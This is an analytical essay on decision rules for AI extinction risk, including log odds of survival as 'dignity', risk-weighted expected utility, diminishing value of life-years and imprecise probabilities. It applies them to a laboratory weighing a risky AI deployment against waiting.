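In his "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky proposes that people who think humanity's chance of survival is close to zero aim for "dignity", measured by humanity's log odds of survival (the logarithm of the odds). Each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity, however low the odds were to begin with. This gives them a reason to do work that would double the chance of survival, which they may otherwise see as pointless because the result would still be close to zero.

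The gamble in the running example raises the odds of survival from 1:99 to 5:95, a factor of 5.2, which adds about 2.4 bits to the log odds. A gamble that raises the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.005% adds almost as much, 2.3 bits, although it saves only a thousandth as many planets.

### The logistic success curve

A graph of the chance of success against its log odds is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue, an investor named Amber hopes that some advice will raise the chance that a startup's trading drones are secure from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, tells her that progress multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against success are a million to one, good advice might improve them fivefold,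 to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Reaching 10% would take more than seven such improvements. If the project had started at 15%, one fivefold improvement in the odds would raise its chance to 47%.

Coral concludes that people should sometimes give up on what they can't save. Yudkowsky's later post uses the same curve to encourage people at the bottom of it. The two pieces of advice are compatible because Amber can look for a better drone company, while humanity has no such alternative.

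One reader who disagreed with most of the post's factual claims still liked the measure, because optimists and pessimists can agree on it. If researchers solved a major problem in alignment, an optimist might lower their estimate of the chance of doom from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist from 99% to 98%. The optimist's estimate halves and the pessimist's hardly changes, but the odds of survival roughly double for both.

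The reader also described a model in which this would happen. Alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds some threshold, θ, that nobody knows. If the quality that researchers might achieve follows a logistic distribution with average m and spread c, then

log odds of success = (m − θ) / c

Raising the average by one unit adds 1/c to the log odds, wherever the threshold is. People who disagree completely about the threshold can therefore agree on how much a piece of research has helped.

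This depends on the shape of the distribution. If quality follows a normal distribution instead, raising the average by half a standard deviation multiplies the odds by 4.6 when the threshold is three standard deviations away, but by only 2.2 when it is half a standard deviation away. Howes (2020) points out in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* that statisticians seem to favour log odds more for mathematical convenience than for realism.

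Howes would like a scale for extinction risk on which every step is worth the same resources, but doubts that log odds provide one. Halving a permanent yearly risk of extinction from 50% to 25% adds two years to humanity's expected future, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% adds a hundred. The first improvement is larger in both percentage points and log odds, but adds much less time. The value of a change in probability depends on what people stand to gain from it, so no scale based on probability alone can measure that value.

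### Averaging log odds

When the probabilities are known, log odds and survival probability always rank two plans in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. The gamble has log odds of −2.9 (using natural logarithms) and waiting has −4.6, so anyone who wants the higher log odds will deploy. The two measures can rank plans differently when a plan's chance of success depends on something unknown.

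Suppose one plan gives humanity a fixed 5% chance of survival. A second plan gives either 0.1% or 20%, depending on an assumption that is equally likely to be true or false.

| Plan | Overall chance of survival | Average log odds | Log odds of the overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 5% | 5% | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Even chance of 0.1% or 20% | 10% | −4.1 | −2.2 |

The second plan saves twice as many planets, but its average log odds are worse, about the same as for a sure 1.6%. The log odds are −1.4 in its good branch and −6.9 in its bad branch, which pulls the average down. Anyone who maximized average log odds would choose the first plan and let half of the possible survivors die.

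Averaging log odds is too cautious when doom is likely, but the preference reverses when survival is likely, and the rule becomes too reckless. For example, suppose one plan gives a 95% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 80% or 99.9%. Averaging log odds favors the second plan, although its overall chance of survival is only about 90%.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post noticed that average log odds also depend on when people find things out. Someone who gives 90% credence to a bleak account (1% survival) and 10% to a hopeful one (50%) has an overall estimate of 5.9%, or log odds of −2.8. Learning which account was true would change their log odds to −4.6 or zero, for an average of −4.1. A person who wanted the highest average would therefore avoid the information, even if it was free and could help them choose a better plan. Eventually everyone learns whether humanity survived,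 and the log odds become plus or minus infinity, which have no meaningful average.

This is only one reading of the proposal, and probably not the one Yudkowsky intended. Taking the log odds of the *overall* probability avoids the reversal, as the last column shows. Another reader remarked that people measure wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally, so calling log odds the unit of dignity doesn't commit anyone to maximizing average log odds. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI described "dignity" as a restatement of the ordinary goal of maximizing the chance of survival and a flourishing civilization, meant to guard against wishful thinking. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* also accepts the log-odds goal and objects only to the gloomy name.

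Yudkowsky's description of his own efforts also suggests that he cares about probability. He says he worked hardest, and burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because the curve is steepest there. Someone who valued every bit of log odds equally would have had no reason to slow down afterward.

In reply to the reader's objection, Yudkowsky compared the pursuit of log odds to careful betting. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling a gambler's money and a 49% chance of losing it all is favorable, but a gambler who staked everything ten times in a row would have only about a 0.1% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. A gambler who expects more opportunities should stake a small fraction each time. Similarly, he said that people should aim for overall probability in the long run, but should look for improvements in log odds in the short run if they expect more of them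 later and see no chance of a single large gain.

Deploying a risky AI doesn't meet those conditions, because it is an attempt at a single large gain and a fatal failure would leave no later bets. The betting analogy favors waiting if better opportunities are likely to come, but that is the ordinary reason to wait and doesn't require a special measure of survival.

The reader also worried that people who confidently expect many future gains in log odds should already have a higher estimate of survival. Seven doublings of the odds would raise a 1% chance to 56%, so someone who was sure they were coming couldn't consistently put survival at 1%. Yudkowsky's pessimism is consistent because he expects only a handful of projects to add a few bits each, and expects bad news to outweigh them.

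### Risk aversion with two outcomes

Risk aversion, a more familiar kind of caution, is the willingness to accept a worse average result in exchange for more certainty. If survival and extinction are the only possible outcomes, and each has the same value under either plan, ordinary risk aversion can't favor waiting, even though a 95% chance of killing everyone sounds like something a risk-averse person would refuse.

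Economists usually represent risk aversion with a utility function, u, that makes each additional gain count for less than the last. Let V be the value of survival, E the value of extinction and p the chance of survival. The plan's expected utility is

u(E) + p × (u(V) − u(E))

The bracket stays positive as long as survival is better than extinction, however strongly u shrinks large gains, so a higher p always gives a higher result.

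Some philosophers think this method can't represent every reasonable kind of caution. Richard Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another, for an average of 50. It seems reasonable for her to choose the first, even though she would enjoy each additional species just as much.

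Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows this choice by adjusting the probabilities instead of the values. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by R(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. R rises from 0 to 1 as p does, and for a cautious person R(p) is lower than p between those endpoints. If R(p) is p to the power of 1.5, an even chance of seeing 100 birds is worth about as much to Sheila as seeing 35 for certain.

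With two outcomes, the theory values a plan at

E + R(p) × (V − E)

Because R always rises with p, deploying again ranks above waiting, since it offers the better odds of survival. With the same R, the 5% chance of survival from deploying counts as 1.1%, and the 1% chance from waiting counts as 0.1%. Deploying is now eleven times as good as waiting instead of five, but the gain has shrunk from four percentage points to one. A cautious person who counted only survival would still deploy, though a smaller drawback than before could change their mind.

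Even a rule that compares plans only by their worst possible outcome gives no reason to wait, since that outcome is extinction under both. Nor does any other rule that ranks a plan higher when the better outcome is more likely. The running example lacks the safe option that risk aversion usually favors, because waiting carries a 99% chance of death.

### Risk aversion with a third outcome

Caution can change the decision when the plans differ in something other than the odds of survival. Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to four possible futures for humanity: a long, extremely happy one, a long, extremely miserable one, a mediocre one, and extinction within a century. The long happy future is as good as the long miserable one is bad, and it is a hundred times as likely, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 compared with 1 in 10 million.

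Preventing extinction is clearly worthwhile by expected value, because a surviving humanity is far more likely to end up very happy than very miserable. But if R(p) = p^1.5, the happy future's weight falls to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's rises to 1.5 in 10 million, nearly five times as much. On these numbers, a moderately risk-averse person should prefer a charity that works toward a painless end for humanity over one that prevents extinction.

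Pettigrew doesn't endorse that advice. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and he wants people to think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions. One reader objected that most people would think it insane to destroy the world over a 1 in 10 million danger, so a theory designed to capture ordinary caution had failed to capture it. Pettigrew replied that expected utility also has strange consequences. For example, raising the chance of a billion-year future by 1 in 100 trillion can have higher expected utility than saving a million lives now.

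The same reasoning could count against the gamble. By expected value, a 0.5% chance of a future worse than extinction outweighs the gamble's advantage only if that future is more than eight times as bad as a good one is good. With Pettigrew's level of risk aversion, 1.4 times as bad is enough. As before, this risk cancels out if waiting carries the same risk.

Pettigrew goes further and argues that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a mountain. They agree about the danger and about how much reaching the summit is worth, but five want to continue and three want to turn back. The leader has to decide for everyone without consulting them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

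If he is right, a laboratory shouldn't rely on its staff's tolerance for risk, since people who build risky AI systems are probably less cautious than average. But the climbers can walk down to safety. If staying on the mountain were 99% likely to kill them, even the most cautious would want the route with the best chance of survival. Another reader objected that a utilitarian leader has no reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, just as she has no reason to adopt their moral views.

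### Diminishing value of extra years

The third outcome can also be as ordinary as ten more years of life. If the gamble fails, people lose the years they would have had by waiting. Those years count for more if the thousandth year of a long life is worth less than the tenth.

Bostrom includes this possibility in some of his models. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them on the spot. To represent this, he uses a standard formula in which the value of a life of L years is proportional to

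L^(1 − γ)

where a higher γ means that extra years lose value faster. He takes a typical estimate of 0.26 from research in health economics. At that level, doubling a lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept the coin toss.

This lowers the risk limit in his simplest comparison, between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. A lifespan of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40 years, but with γ at 0.26 it is only about 14 times as valuable. The highest acceptable risk of death therefore falls from 97% to about 93%. The 95% risk in the running example is below the original limit but above the new one.

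Near-certain doom makes not deploying the AI less attractive. The table shows the probability of success needed to justify deployment if the default chance of survival is 1% and the catastrophe is ten years away.

| Years that survivors can expect to live | All years equally valuable | Extra years worth less (γ = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26% | 36% |
| 250 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 1,400 | 1.7% | 3.6% |

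With a 5% chance of success, the gamble now breaks even only if survivors live for about 760 years, so it is still better if they live for 1,400 years but no longer breaks even if they live for 250. Moderate risk aversion can therefore reverse the decision for someone who cares mainly about people now alive and expects success to extend their lives only modestly.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the same adjustment makes immediate launch the best choice less often and lengthens the optimal wait, especially when that wait was short. It also somewhat lowers the risk at launch. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not "radically alter the overall picture". That is a fair summary across a wide range of cases, but the adjustment does change the decision for a plan whose risk falls between 93% and 97%.

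### Probabilities known only as ranges

All these calculations assume that the laboratory can put a single number on each probability. Its staff might instead say that the gamble has a 0% to 15% chance of succeeding, that the chance of surviving by default is 0.5% to 3%, and that they have no basis for anything more precise.

One response is to judge each plan by its worst case. The gamble then has no chance of success and waiting has a 0.5% chance, so the laboratory should wait. If the laboratory instead uses the midpoint of each range, the gamble has a 7.5% chance and waiting has a 1.75% chance, so it should deploy. Staff who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about what to do because they use different decision rules.

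Caution about unknown probabilities is common. Many people would rather bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn that is half red than from one whose mixture is unknown, even when they can choose which color to bet on. This caution differs from the risk aversion in the earlier examples, which assumed known probabilities, so the proof for two outcomes doesn't rule it out.

Such caution has some merit here. An estimated chance of success deserves more trust when it rests on evidence about the AI than when it reflects ignorance, and a range that includes zero may mean that nobody has shown the plan can work. The laboratory's estimates are also likely to be biased in its own favor. Requiring the plan to look better under pessimistic assumptions would be one way to set the high bar that Karnofsky wants.

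A commenter on *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on why it can be reasonable to choose a bet that will probably lose, describes a similar instinct. In a real emergency, the commenter might save one person for certain instead of taking a 1% chance of saving a thousand, because the 1% estimate could easily be wrong, while someone who is 99.9% sure of saving one life must have a clear and robust reason. But when the commenter imagines having enough time to become sure that the chance really is 1%, the gamble seems much better because it saves more lives in expectation.

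The commenter's doubt could justify lowering the estimate instead of adopting a special rule for uncertain probabilities. If the laboratory thinks its AI is more likely to be at the bottom of the range than at the top, it can give the low figures more weight, rather than looking only at the worst case and ignoring whatever else it knows.

The worst-case result also depends entirely on the ends of the ranges, which are probably the figures the staff know least about. If the lowest plausible chance of success were 0.6% rather than zero, deploying would have the better worst case. If instead the lowest plausible default were zero, the two plans would tie.

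A compromise is to give the worst case a weight of w and the best case the remaining weight. The gamble is then better when

(1 − w) × 15% > w × 0.5% + (1 − w) × 3%

This is true whenever w is below 96%. Only someone who ignores the best case almost completely would wait.

Another cautious approach, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. If the laboratory deploys and the least favorable figures are right, it has given up a 3% chance of survival for nothing. If it waits and the figures most favorable to the gamble are right, it has given up a 15% chance for a 0.5% one, a loss of 14.5 percentage points. Deploying is the cautious choice by this standard, so a preference for caution doesn't identify a single rule when both options are dangerous.

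The midpoint rule isn't neutral either. It gives the right average, 7.5%, if every value from 0% to 15% is equally likely. But people who don't know whether a plan's chance of success is closer to 10%, 1% or 0.1% might consider each tenfold range equally likely. If the gamble's chance of success could be anywhere from one in a million to 15%, spreading belief this way gives an average of about 1.3%. The chance of surviving by default, spread the same way between 0.5% and 3%, averages about 1.4%, so waiting is slightly better. If the lower limit for the gamble is one in ten thousand instead, its average is 2% and the gamble is better.

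A stricter rule would allow the laboratory to deploy only if the gamble was better for every pair of values in the two ranges. Here the lowest estimate of the gamble's chance of success would have to exceed 3%, the highest estimate of the chance of surviving without it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to act, which seems appropriate when they are risking everyone else's lives. However, they may hold back and then face a disaster that they could probably have made less likely. A laboratory that accepts the rule has a strong reason to find out whether its AI has any real chance of working, since better evidence could raise the bottom of the range or show that the plan was hopeless.
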